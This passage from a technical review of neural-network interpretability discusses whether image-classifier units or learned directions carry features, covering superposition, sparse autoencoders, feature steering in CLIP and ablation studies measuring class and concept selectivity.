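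Rotating a layer's activations loses no information. Let $f(x)$ be the layer's activation for picture $x$, $Q$ the rotation and $g$ the rest of the network. The rotated activation is $r = Qf(x)$, and a network that computes $g(Q^{T}r)$ gives exactly the same answers as before. Yet the full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. If random directions were as meaningful as units, the number should have stayed about the same.

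Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on two other AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on scenes, and both lost many of their detectors. To check that a network can learn from rotated activations, they retrained only the layers above the rotation. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. One example helps explain their disagreement with Szegedy and colleagues. The top images for the best head direction in a rotated layer looked highly consistent, but that direction's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best unit's.

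So units do have a special status in this network, perhaps because ReLU acts on each unit separately. But the test compares them only with random directions, which spread their weight over all 256 units. A random direction would almost certainly miss a detector that combines eight units, so researchers have to search for one.

### Learning the best combination of units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, searched for the best combination of units for each concept in Broden, mainly in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. They used the same threshold as Bau and colleagues, so each unit $k$ is on at the positions where its activation $A_k$ is above its own threshold $T_k$. They then learned one weight per unit and predicted where the concept appears:

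$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_k w_k \cdot \mathbb{1}[A_k(x) > T_k]\right)$$

The bracketed term is 1 where the unit is on and 0 elsewhere, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The prediction is "concept present" wherever that value is above 0.5. Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one part of Broden and tested them on another, which matters because 256 adjustable weights can fit chance patterns that a single unit can't. They also learned weights for a simpler task, deciding whether the concept is anywhere in the picture.

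The table gives the share of concepts for which the learned combination did at least as well as the best single unit.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it anywhere in the picture | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

Combinations of units outlined concepts about two to four times as well as single units in networks trained with labels, and five to six times as well in networks trained without them. Even for colours, which seem simple enough for one unit, the gain was up to fourfold. Most of the exceptions look like failures of the training procedure. In the last layer, single units detected 133 concepts better than combinations did, and 103 of those concepts had at most 20 training pictures.

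To find out how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi retrained with only the units that had the largest weights. In the last layer, outlining worked best with about 8 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The scores for parts and materials fell when they added more units, which they attribute to unstable training, so 8 may be too low. The need for about 128 units for colours supports the idea, also suggested by the results of Baloian and colleagues, that late layers spread information about colour over many units.

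Some units also matched several concepts. One unit in the last layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. In the first layer, about 15% of the units were the best unit for at least 20 concepts, although some sharing is unavoidable with 682 concepts and only 64 units.

Labels for single units still help find the right combination of units. From the third layer on, a unit's IoU for a concept was significantly correlated with its learned weight in that combination for about 80% of concepts. A unit-by-unit search therefore tends to find some, but not all, of the units in the combination.

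A learned combination of units shows what information can be extracted from a layer, which may differ from what the network uses. The weights for "wheel" pointed in nearly the same direction as those for "bicycle", with a cosine similarity of 0.86, where 1 means identical directions. The training may have used bicycle frames as a clue to wheels. Removing this "wheel" direction would then also remove much of the network's information about bicycles.

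### Three features in two units

A combination of units can be better than any single unit even when there are as many units as features, as with A and B above. Networks may also have more features to store than units. Barez and colleagues describe this idea, the superposition hypothesis, as the claim that a layer has many more features than dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains polysemantic units by noting that the axes chosen by a network's designers need not match the feature directions that training produces.

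Two units can store three features if fur activates only unit A, wheels activate only unit B, and stripes activate both. Three units in the next layer can then recover the features by computing A − B for fur, B − A for wheels and A + B − 1 for stripes, with ReLU turning any negative result into zero.

| Picture | A | B | Fur signal | Wheel signal | Stripe signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
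| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stripes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur and wheels | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network recovers each feature perfectly when it appears alone, but when fur and wheels appear together, the network detects stripes instead. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent from most pictures, so that such errors are rare.

Both units are polysemantic, since unit A responds to fur and stripes and the other unit responds to stripes and wheels. If each feature appears in 1% of pictures and no two appear together, unit A has an index of 0.98 for both fur and stripes. The AlexNet unit that scored above 0.8 for both maypoles and chainsaws might be a case of this. Ablating unit A would erase fur, but it would also make stripes indistinguishable from wheels, so the damage would not measure the importance of fur. To remove fur alone,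 an experimenter can subtract the strength of the fur signal from A's activation. The next layer then receives the same input from a picture of fur as from a picture with none of the three features, and its input from pictures of stripes or wheels doesn't change.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this behaviour in small artificial networks and notes that polysemantic and clean units can occur in the same layer. In InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), polysemantic units are more common in later layers. That fits the theory, because high-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges, and rare features that share a unit are less likely to be active at the same time. The paper makes only cautious claims about how much else carries over from its toy networks. The fourfold gains for colours also suggest that units in early layers, though cleaner, can still be poor proxies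 for features.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Net2Vec needs labelled pictures of each concept, so it can't find a feature that nobody thought to label. A sparse autoencoder learns directions from a layer's activations alone. It rewrites each activation $v$ as a sum of a few directions from a large set:

$$\hat{v} = b + \sum_i f_i(v)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i(v)$ is how strongly it is present and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder computes each $f_i$ as a weighted sum of the layer's units, followed by ReLU. In the simplest version, training minimises

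$$\|v - \hat{v}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(v)|$$

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises using many directions or using them strongly. A learned feature is one direction $d_i$ together with its activation $f_i$. Researchers can find the images that activate it most and label it as they would a unit, but training doesn't guarantee that it will be something people can name.

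The penalty on the strengths pushes the autoencoder toward using few directions to reconstruct an activation. In the three-feature example, it can reconstruct the activation for stripes, (1, 1), from the fur and wheels directions at strength 1 each, for a total penalty of 2. If it has a stripe direction of length 1, it can get an equally good reconstruction from that direction alone at a strength of about 1.41, which lowers the penalty. But a picture with both fur and wheels produces the same activation, so the autoencoder can't distinguish the two cases and will represent both as stripes.

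The value of $\lambda$ sets the balance between accuracy and sparsity. Another version, called TopK, keeps only the $K$ strongest features and sets the others to zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that a smaller $K$ gave more monosemantic features, meaning features closer to a single concept, but poorer reconstructions. The autoencoder captured 31.3% of the variation in the activations with $K = 1$, 66.8% with $K = 20$ and 74.9% with $K = 50$. No single value of $\lambda$ or $K$ is correct, and different values can produce different features.

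### The missing curve detectors

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had found units there that each respond to curves at a particular angle, but they found no units for some angles. Gorton trained the autoencoders on activations from ImageNet photographs, with two to eight times as many features as units, and tested the learned features on artificial curves of many angles and sizes. Some features matched the known curve units, and others responded to the missing angles. Ablating only the units labelled as curve detectors would therefore leave some curve features in place.

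The autoencoders also split some polysemantic units. One unit responded to boundaries with fur on one side, and its activity separated into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. Another unit, which responded to curves at two very different angles, separated mainly into two ordinary curve detectors and a third feature that still responded to both curves. When Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the third feature came from an imperfect autoencoder.

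Gorton looked at images from ten levels of activation, not just the highest, so these labels have better support than most. But Gorton describes the paper as a very early report, and its evidence rests on examples. Gorton doesn't measure how many units split cleanly or ablate any of the new features.

### Scoring learned features in newer networks

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* measures the improvement across whole layers of CLIP, using a score that needs no labels. A second image network, DINOv2, rates how similar two pictures are. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of pictures, with more weight on pairs in which both pictures activate the feature strongly:

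$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n \neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Here $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of pictures $n$ and $m$, and $a_n$ is the feature's activation for picture $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead, but then a feature active for only a few pictures could never score near 1, as the best ones do.)

People mostly agreed with the score. The experimenters showed them the top 16 images for each of two units or learned features and asked which set was more focused on the same thing. The majority choice matched the score in 79.0% of cases overall, with agreement ranging from 55.7% when the two scores were nearly equal to 93.5% when they were far apart.

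The best original unit in each layer scored 0.01, while the best learned features scored between 0.57 and 1. This wasn't only because the autoencoders had more features to choose from. In the last layer, even an autoencoder with as many features as the layer had units gave better scores for about 90% of its features.

The gap probably exaggerates the difference, though. A CLIP unit's activation can be positive or negative, and rescaling turns a middling activation into a value near 0.5. Nearly every picture then gets substantial weight, and the unit's score approaches the average similarity of random pictures, even if the pictures that activate it most all show the same thing. Unlike the activations in the 2018 networks, CLIP's also come from a running total that each layer adds to, without a ReLU on each unit, so there is less reason to expect features to line up with units.

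The score also depends on DINOv2's measure of similarity, so a clean detector of a colour could score badly because objects of that colour look different in other ways. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) proposes a score that uses neither concept labels nor an outside network.

### Editing a learned feature

Experimenters also have to change a feature and see what happens to the output, because a clean feature may not be an important one. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) did this for a smaller CLIP network in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "A photo of a tabby cat" and choosing the closest match. Their autoencoders learned 49,152 features from activations with 768 units.

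They first set features to a very high strength and measured the effect on CLIP's probabilities for 5,000 words. Their score is about 1 if the edit moves all the probability to one word, and about 1/n if it spreads the probability evenly over n words. Of 12,000 features in the last layer, 1,322 scored above 0.1, and about 100 moved almost all the probability to a single word. One feature, for instance, made CLIP label any picture a dragon.

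Joseph and colleagues report that features gave access to about 550 of the words, compared with about 50 for the original units. But they tested a quarter of each, or about 12,000 features and only about 190 units. Units therefore gave access to more words per component tested, and the autoencoder's advantage came from having many more features. Also, turning a feature up far beyond its normal range shows what effect it can have, but not how much the network relies on it.

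Joseph and colleagues' ablations are closer to the experiment needed here. They used two sets of photographs in which a clue misleads the classifier. In CelebA, CLIP had to tell men from women, and the misleading clue was blond hair. In Waterbirds, it had to tell water birds from land birds, and the misleading clue was the background. They selected the learned features whose average activation was higher on pictures with the misleading clue, and set them to zero. They then did the same with the original units.

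The table gives accuracy over all pictures and for the group with the lowest accuracy, using the layers where removing learned features worked best.

| | Nothing removed | Learned features removed | Units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, all pictures | 92.8% | 93.6% | 92.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 77.8% | 81.1% | 77.8% |
| Waterbirds, all pictures | 68.8% | 72.0% | 68.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 22.4% | 24.6% | 22.4% |

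The gains are modest, but removing hair colour and background, which are features rather than classes, changed the class predictions. When Joseph and colleagues accepted a small loss of accuracy in the other groups, accuracy in the worst group rose more, to 86.7% in CelebA and 36.6% in Waterbirds.

The results for units don't show that the units were unimportant. For each layer, Joseph and colleagues searched for the set of units whose removal gave the best accuracy. The Waterbirds figures for units were identical in all twelve layers, probably because removing units only lowered accuracy and the search therefore removed few or none. This would be expected if each unit also carried other features that the classifier needed.

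They also removed features that respond to writing, because CLIP often mislabels an object as a tiger if "tiger" is written on it. Setting 495 of the 49,152 features to zero raised accuracy on three sets of pictures with misleading writing, from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by only 0.7 percentage points. A test of overall accuracy would have made these features look unimportant despite their large effect on pictures with writing.

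Editing a single feature can also change the output of other kinds of network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the experimenters gave a blank white picture to LLaVA, a language model that receives its images through CLIP, and asked for a love poem. As they increased the activation of a pencil feature, the poem became more and more about pencils. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) uses a similar edit to label features.

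### Different training runs, different features

The features an autoencoder finds in a trained network can change from one training run to the next, even though the network's own units are fixed. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) compares autoencoders trained on the same DINOv2 activations from different random starting points. The feature directions they learned had a similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical sets. An experimenter could therefore ablate a "fur" feature from one run and find no close match for it in another.

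As a remedy, *Archetypal SAE* proposes building every direction as a weighted average of typical activations. This seemed to make the runs agree, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026) point out in *Ablating Archetypes* that the runs had started from identical directions, so they agreed before any training. In their own test on a small language model, with a random start for each run, ordinary autoencoders ended up closer together (a distance of about 0.17, where 0 means identical) than archetypal ones (about 0.35).

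The drop to 0.17 is mildly encouraging, because it shows that the activations themselves lead ordinary autoencoders to learn similar directions. The result comes from a language model, though, and may not hold for images. Brzozowski and Chung note that researchers also disagree about whether the TopK version is more or less stable than the version with a penalty. For an ablation study, it is sensible to train several autoencoders and keep only the features that appear in most of them. A feature's recurrence is weaker evidence if the training runs share a starting point.

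A feature may also need more than one direction. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, group directions into blocks, so that a feature can vary within a small region of the layer's activations. In artificial data with known structure, three versions of the block method recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each component, while ordinary TopK autoencoders recovered about 53%. In DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, the features they found typically had two to four dimensions.

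They also returned to the curve detectors in InceptionV1 and found that all of them read from one continuous structure. A curve's angle can take any value, like a position on a ring, and a detector for 30 degrees sits next to detectors for 20 and 40. The number of curve detectors therefore depends partly on how finely the autoencoder divides the ring, and Gorton's "missing" detectors may be further points on it. Removing one detector would do little harm because its neighbours respond to almost the same curves. To test whether curves matter, an experimenter would have to remove the whole block.

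### What an ablation of units can miss

The 2018 selectivity experiments ablated single units, as most ablation studies do. Suppose 16 units each contribute 1 to a fur signal, and a unit in the next layer switches on when the total is above 10. Removing any one unit leaves a total of 15, so the next layer still detects the fur. Testing each unit in turn would suggest that fur-selective units don't matter, even if the network couldn't recognise cats without the fur signal. Removing the direction that combines all 16 units would reduce the total to zero.

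Even if no single unit is selective for a feature, a direction (a weighted combination of units) may be. The reverse error can occur with a polysemantic unit, which may seem to represent one feature but also responds to unrelated ones. When Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to have less selective units, they had to check whether the selectivity had simply moved to other directions.

An experimenter can remove a learned feature by subtracting $f_i(v)\,d_i$ from the activation $v$. This is better than feeding the network the autoencoder's reconstruction, which can leave out a third of the variation and would itself lower accuracy. The experimenter can then compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing other directions in the same layer that change the activation by a similar amount. Without this matching, strong features would look important just because removing them changes the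 activation more.

The result could still be null, because directions can have near-copies just as units can, and the network may classify cats by their ears when the fur signal is gone. The ablations by Joseph and colleagues don't settle this, because they removed whole groups of features chosen for their link to one misleading clue. To extend the 2018 test, someone would have to rank individual features by selectivity, remove them one at a time, and check whether removing the more selective ones does more damage.

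## Removing units to see whether they matter

The most direct comparison of class and feature selectivity so far comes from ablating single units. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) scored the units of one network for class selectivity and for how well they matched a labelled concept. They then ablated each unit to see which score better predicted the damage. The result depended on whether they measured damage to all classes together or to one class.

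That is one of several choices in an ablation study that can change the result.

| Choice | Effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Fix the unit at zero or at its average | Zero also takes away the constant part of a unit that is always active. The average adds a weak signal to pictures that had none. |
| Remove one unit or several | One unit looks dispensable if it has near-copies. A group may take several features with it. |
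| Retrain afterwards or not | Retraining shows whether a network can manage without the unit, not whether it was using it. |
| Measure all classes or the worst-hit class | The overall figure hides damage to a few classes. The worst-hit class exaggerates damage through chance. |
| Compare with other units or with random directions | Other units from the same layer rule out effects of depth. Random directions show how much damage to expect by chance. |

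### What to put in the unit's place

Suppose a unit's activation is 10 for the 5% of pictures that show fur and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.5. Fixing it at zero removes the fur signal from the fur pictures and leaves the others unchanged. Fixing it at 0.5 removes almost as much of that signal and also adds a faint fur signal to all the other pictures. This may be why Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage than fixing them at zero.

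If a unit is always active, fixing it at its average activation disrupts the network less than fixing it at zero. Suppose a unit's activation is 0.9 for fur and 0.8 for everything else. The fur signal is only 0.1, but fixing the unit at zero lowers its activation by at least 0.8 on every picture. The next layer's weights are adapted to receiving that 0.8, so the layer may make mistakes even on pictures without fur. Amjad and colleagues note that fixing a unit at a constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the biases, which are the fixed numbers that units in the next layer add to their totals. Using the average therefore compensates for the constant input that the next layer would lose if the unit were fixed at zero.

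This could distort a comparison between selective and unselective units. The always-active unit has a selectivity index of only 0.06, so it counts as unselective, but setting it to zero may do a lot of damage because that removes its constant output. An experimenter can check for this by repeating the ablations with each unit set to its average activation instead of zero. In the networks that Amjad and colleagues trained with dropout, setting units to zero did less harm than setting them to their averages, especially in the second layer. In networks trained with a penalty on large weights, using the average sometimes did less harm.

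Later researchers have tried other replacements. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared four in language models and vision transformers: zero, the average, an activation taken from another input, and a value at the peak of the unit's distribution of activations. The least damaging choice varied with the model and the setting, while activations from other inputs usually did the most damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, propose using the constant that does the least damage. If $L(c)$ is the loss with the unit fixed at $c$ and $L_0$ is the loss of the intact network, the unit's importance is

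$$\min_c L(c) - L_0$$

Any damage that remains can't be due to a badly chosen constant. Li and Janson report that this method is better than earlier ones at identifying the components a model uses to recall facts. They describe zeros, averages and added noise as heuristics, which seems fair because each can be the most misleading choice for some units.

### The bed unit

Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 on ImageNet and on a version of Places with 365 kinds of scene. They ablated units by setting them to zero, without retraining, and tested the networks on new pictures, 200 per class for Places and 50 per class for ImageNet.

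One unit in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet responds to beds. Removing it lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered its accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. All 365 classes have the same number of test pictures, so the overall drop is the average of the class drops, and a loss of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 23/365, or 0.06 points. Youth hostels and bedrooms together account for about half of the overall drop.

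Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered performance on the waterfall class by 50 points and also hurt performance on fountains and hot springs. In the ImageNet-trained AlexNet, removing a wheel unit did the most harm to performance on classes in which wheels are an important part. Another unit in that network responded to trade signs on a white background, and removing it hurt performance on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. These results are what one would expect if feature detectors matter because they help the network recognize classes that have the feature. The examples are hand-picked, though, so the figures for whole layers are more informative.

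For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the scene network, removing just that unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, although no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point. Accuracy on some classes rose slightly when a unit was removed, but those classes had no obvious connection with what the unit detected.

Zhou and colleagues also removed several units per class. They chose the units one at a time, each time removing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered a class's accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

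The comparison with random units is useful but not quite fair. At every step, the procedure picks the unit whose removal does the most damage. If it picks and tests units on the same pictures, some of the 28 points will be due to chance, which doesn't inflate the result for random units. The gap is probably too large for chance to explain most of it, and a later study by Bau and colleagues used separate pictures for choosing units and for testing them.

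### Class selectivity and concept alignment compared

Zhou and colleagues then asked which properties of a unit predict the damage from removing it. They measured class selectivity with the same index as Morcos and colleagues, and feature selectivity with concept alignment, the unit's highest IoU with any of the roughly 1,200 labelled concepts in Broden. They ranked the units of the scene-trained AlexNet by each score and compared the rankings with the damage.

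| | Damage to overall accuracy | Damage to the worst-hit class |
|---|---|---|
| Units with higher class selectivity | Less | More |
| Units with higher concept alignment | Less | More, but the link is weaker |
| Units with larger weights | More | More |

Removing units that closely matched a concept tended to reduce overall accuracy less than removing units that didn't, so the finding about class selectivity extended to features. For the worst-hit class, removing units with higher class selectivity or concept alignment tended to do more damage. Concept alignment predicted this damage less well, which Zhou and colleagues suggest is because concept-aligned units contribute to many classes. A wheel unit helps the network recognise cars, lorries and bicycles, so removing it may slightly reduce accuracy on several classes rather than greatly reduce it on one.

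This is the best evidence available on whether the class finding extends to features, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the correlations pool units from all layers. Units that match objects are most common in the late layers, where ablation does less damage. As in the 2018 experiments, pooling could therefore make concept-aligned units look unimportant for overall accuracy even if they were the more important units within each layer.

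The other weakness is ranking units by IoU. Even perfect colour detectors get a low IoU, so colour units in early layers rank near the bottom, alongside units that match nothing. If those colour units are important, the ranking will make feature selectivity wrongly appear unimportant.

The correlation between a unit's class selectivity and the damage that removing it does to the worst-affected class is also modest, at about 0.22 in magnitude. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2018 experiments, report this figure and call it significant but relatively weak. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many were unimportant even when judged by the worst-affected class.

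Zhou and colleagues got a stronger result when they tried to predict which class would suffer most from a unit's removal. They trained AlexNet on Places five times from different starting points, fitted a simple classifier to the units in the last convolutional layer of three networks, and tested it on the other two. The classifier predicted the worst-hit class correctly for 38.67% of units when given each unit's IoU with every concept, and for 38.08% when given each unit's class selectivity for every class.

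Random guessing would be right about once in 365 tries. The two scores differ by only three of the 512 units tested, so knowing which features a unit matches is about as useful for predicting the worst-hit class as knowing which classes it prefers. However, the prediction uses the whole list of concepts, not the strength of the best match, so it isn't evidence that more selective units matter more.

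### The worst of 365 classes

The worst-hit class always looks somewhat damaged, even if the unit did nothing useful. Removing any unit changes the activations a little, and some pictures near the border between two classes will switch sides. Suppose that in a class of 200 pictures, an average of eight switch from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. The expected change is zero, but one class will lose a few more than it gains and another will gain a few more than it loses. If a share $p$ of $n$ pictures switches in each direction, the standard deviation of the change in class accuracy is about

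$$\sqrt{2p/n}$$

With $p = 0.04$ and $n = 200$, the standard deviation is 2 percentage points. Among 365 classes, the worst-hit class will typically be about three standard deviations below the average, an apparent drop in accuracy of about 6 points. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 50 pictures per class, the same calculation gives about 13 points. A 10-point drop in the worst-hit class is therefore not strong evidence by itself, but a 50-point drop is far more than chance would produce at this rate of switching.

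Removing units that disturb the network more will also make more pictures switch, which raises the part of the worst-class drop that is due to chance. This may be one reason removing units with larger weights did more damage to the worst-hit class. It is less likely to explain the link with class selectivity, unless removing selective units also causes more switching.

One fix is to split the test pictures in half, then use one half to find the worst-hit class and the other to measure its drop. In the example above, the drop in the second half would average zero. As a control, Zhou and colleagues instead applied a random rotation to a layer's activations, removed one of the new axes, and rotated back. The worst-hit class for each random direction is also picked from 365, so chance inflates that drop too.

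In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the last block of ResNet-18, removing units did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing random directions did. Removing units also reduced overall accuracy more, but the difference was so small that Zhou and colleagues had to magnify the scale a thousandfold to show it. The success in predicting the worst-hit class is further evidence that the damage was not due to chance, because a class hit hardest by chance could not be predicted across separately trained networks.

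The damage from removing a unit also depends on how the network was trained. Adding batch normalisation to every convolutional layer of AlexNet left its accuracy about the same, but removing a unit did less damage to the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues also trained a version with 50% dropout in the last convolutional layer, which greatly reduced both the damage from removing any one unit in that layer and the number of units that matched a concept. Removing units from the layer below did more damage than before, perhaps because those units had taken over some of the specialised work. The version with dropout was 2% less accurate, so it had lost little information overall, and much of what single units had carried must have been spread across the layer.

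### Redundancy within a layer

If information is spread over many units, removing them one at a time shows very little. In *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018), Amjad, Liu and Geiger therefore removed units in ranked groups. They trained each fully connected network 35 or 50 times, so a result is unlikely to depend on one unusual run.

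They treated each unit as either on or off and measured its selectivity by

$$\max_y D_{KL}(P_{T|Y=y} \,\|\, P_T)$$

Here $P_T$ gives the probabilities that the unit is on or off over all pictures, and $P_{T|Y=y}$ gives them for pictures of class $y$. The score, called KL selectivity, is high if the unit behaves very differently for at least one class than it does overall. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for only one class scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, and a unit that is on for five classes scores 1 bit. The score therefore ranks these two units in the same order as the selectivity index.

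In the first hidden layer of a network trained on pictures of clothes, removing the 80 most selective of the 100 units left accuracy 30.7 percentage points lower than removing 80 random units. Removing the 80 least selective left it 15.2 points higher than random removal did. In a digit network trained with dropout, the corresponding gaps for mutual information were 47.4 and 21.9 points. These effects are large, though removing single units from the same layers might have shown almost no effect.

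But selectivity didn't predict importance in every network. In a digit network with both batch normalisation and dropout, removing the 80 most selective units lowered accuracy by only 13 points, and removing the 80 least selective did no less damage than removing 80 at random. In a clothing network trained with dropout, with only 20 units per hidden layer, the selective units in the first layer were less important than the others. Amjad and colleagues think such a small network has too few units to dedicate any to a single class at that stage.

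Part of the link between selectivity and importance may also come from dead units, which are never active. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 units seemed to be active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, and removing all the others had a negligible effect. A dead unit scores zero for selectivity and does no damage when removed, so a layer with many dead units will show a link even if selectivity makes no difference among the live ones. Excluding dead units from the ranking would solve this.

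The next layer of the same network had 500 units. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-scoring units to destroy the network's ability to classify, yet 100 of those were enough for full accuracy. Classification clearly depends on the information these units carry, but the layer is so redundant that removing any one of them would probably change nothing.

The opposite problem seems to occur in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, where removing random units often did less harm than removing either the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring units. Amjad and colleagues suspect that those units carry class information only in combination, which scoring each unit separately would miss.

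All of these scores measure information about classes, and general feature detectors can score low and still be essential. When Amjad and colleagues ranked both hidden layers of the digit network together by how much the units varied, the 101 lowest were mostly in the first layer. In the network trained with dropout, removing those 101 units left accuracy 51.2 points lower than removing units at random. They attribute this to the first layer extracting general features that the second needs. If so, general features matter as a group, but the result doesn't show whether the more feature-selective units matter more than the rest.

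Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, removed a random half of the units in a layer of small convolutional networks and found that accuracy fell far more on some classes than on others. In a network for handwritten Japanese characters, removing units from the first layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one class and 0.4 on another. They suggest that a similar difference among digits may arise because the network stores some classes more redundantly. Since some classes are more sensitive to the removal of random units, an experimenter who claims that fur units matter to cats should compare the effect on cats of removing those units with the effect of removing random ones.

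Redundancy can also make accuracy hold steady at first and then collapse as more units are removed. Zhao and Zhang (2021) ranked units for each class with a measure based on topology and removed them one by one. They observed what they call a kind of phase transition in accuracy and loss, so whether a study finds a large effect or none can depend on how many units it removes.

### Twenty units per class

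Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, repeated the class-by-class experiment on VGG-16, trained on 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one hurt performance on a given class in the training pictures. They then tested groups of units on new pictures, which avoids choosing and testing units on the same pictures.

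Class accuracy here means how well the network tells one class from all the others, with both sides counting equally, so guessing gives 50%. The four most important units for recognizing ski resorts detect snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| | Ski resort accuracy | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| Without the 4 most important units | 64.0% | not given |
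| Without the 20 most important units | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| With only those 20 units | 77.7% | 2.1% |

If the intact network hardly ever mistakes another scene for a ski resort, 81.4% means that it recognises about 63% of ski resorts. Without the 20 units, it would recognise only about 7%. Overall accuracy fell by less than one point, so measuring only that would have missed almost all of the damage.

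The pattern held across the 365 classes. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0% on average, close to guessing. Removing the other 492 units instead lowered it by only 3.6% on average. The intact layer may be redundant for some features, but evidently not enough to make up for the loss of a class's 20 most important units.

Bau and colleagues chose these units by how much damage removing them did, regardless of their labels, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether feature-selective units matter more. To address this, they listed the four most important units for each of the 365 classes and counted how many lists each of the 512 units appeared on, which is about three on average. Units that appeared on more lists tended to have a higher IoU with their concept, and units that were important to at most one class matched concepts less well.

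This favours the view that feature selectivity matters, but it seems to conflict with the finding that removing concept-aligned units does less damage to overall accuracy. One possible reason for the conflict is that Bau and colleagues compared units within a single layer, so differences in depth could not distort their result. Another is that they counted the classes a unit matters to and ignored the size of the damage. A unit that is fairly important to ten classes would score high on their count, even if removing it barely lowered overall accuracy.

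The result may also reflect how common a concept is. Trees and mountains appear in many kinds of scene, so a tree unit is useful for many classes. Large, common objects may also be easier for a unit to match at the chosen threshold, which would raise the unit's IoU. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by comparing units that detect equally common things but differ in how closely they match them.

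Bau and colleagues did choose units by concept in a second experiment, on a network that generates pictures of churches. From one layer, they removed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees. This reduced the area of trees, measured in pixels, by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed the same, and the network filled in the walls and windows that the trees had hidden. The units' labels therefore correctly described what the units do in this network. The result may not hold for classifiers, where a tree unit responds to trees in the picture instead of helping to draw them.

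### Units that a probe finds informative

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of some units to test whether those units carry particular information. Probes can be trained on feature labels as easily as on class labels, so they are well suited to finding feature-selective units. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether the units most useful to a probe are also the ones a network relies on.

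They used four ImageNet classifiers: AlexNet, VGG-16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-101. For a given class and layer, they computed each unit's selectivity (here, the difference between its average activation for that class and for others) and its magnitude (its average activation for all pictures). They sorted the units into four bands by selectivity, then split each band into four by magnitude, which gave 16 groups of equal size. They then trained a probe on each group and, separately, ablated each group.

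They measured damage by how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all classes. If the correct class for a picture is "junco", a small bird, and it ranks first before the ablation and fourth afterwards, the damage is 3. This measure can detect damage even when the network had already misclassified the picture before the ablation.

Probes did well both on the groups of units most selective for the class and on groups that responded much more to other classes. But removing units that preferred other classes had no effect. Removing the group that was both most selective for the class and most active usually did far more damage than removing any other group. This was clearest in AlexNet and VGG-16. In ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2, removing other groups also did damage.

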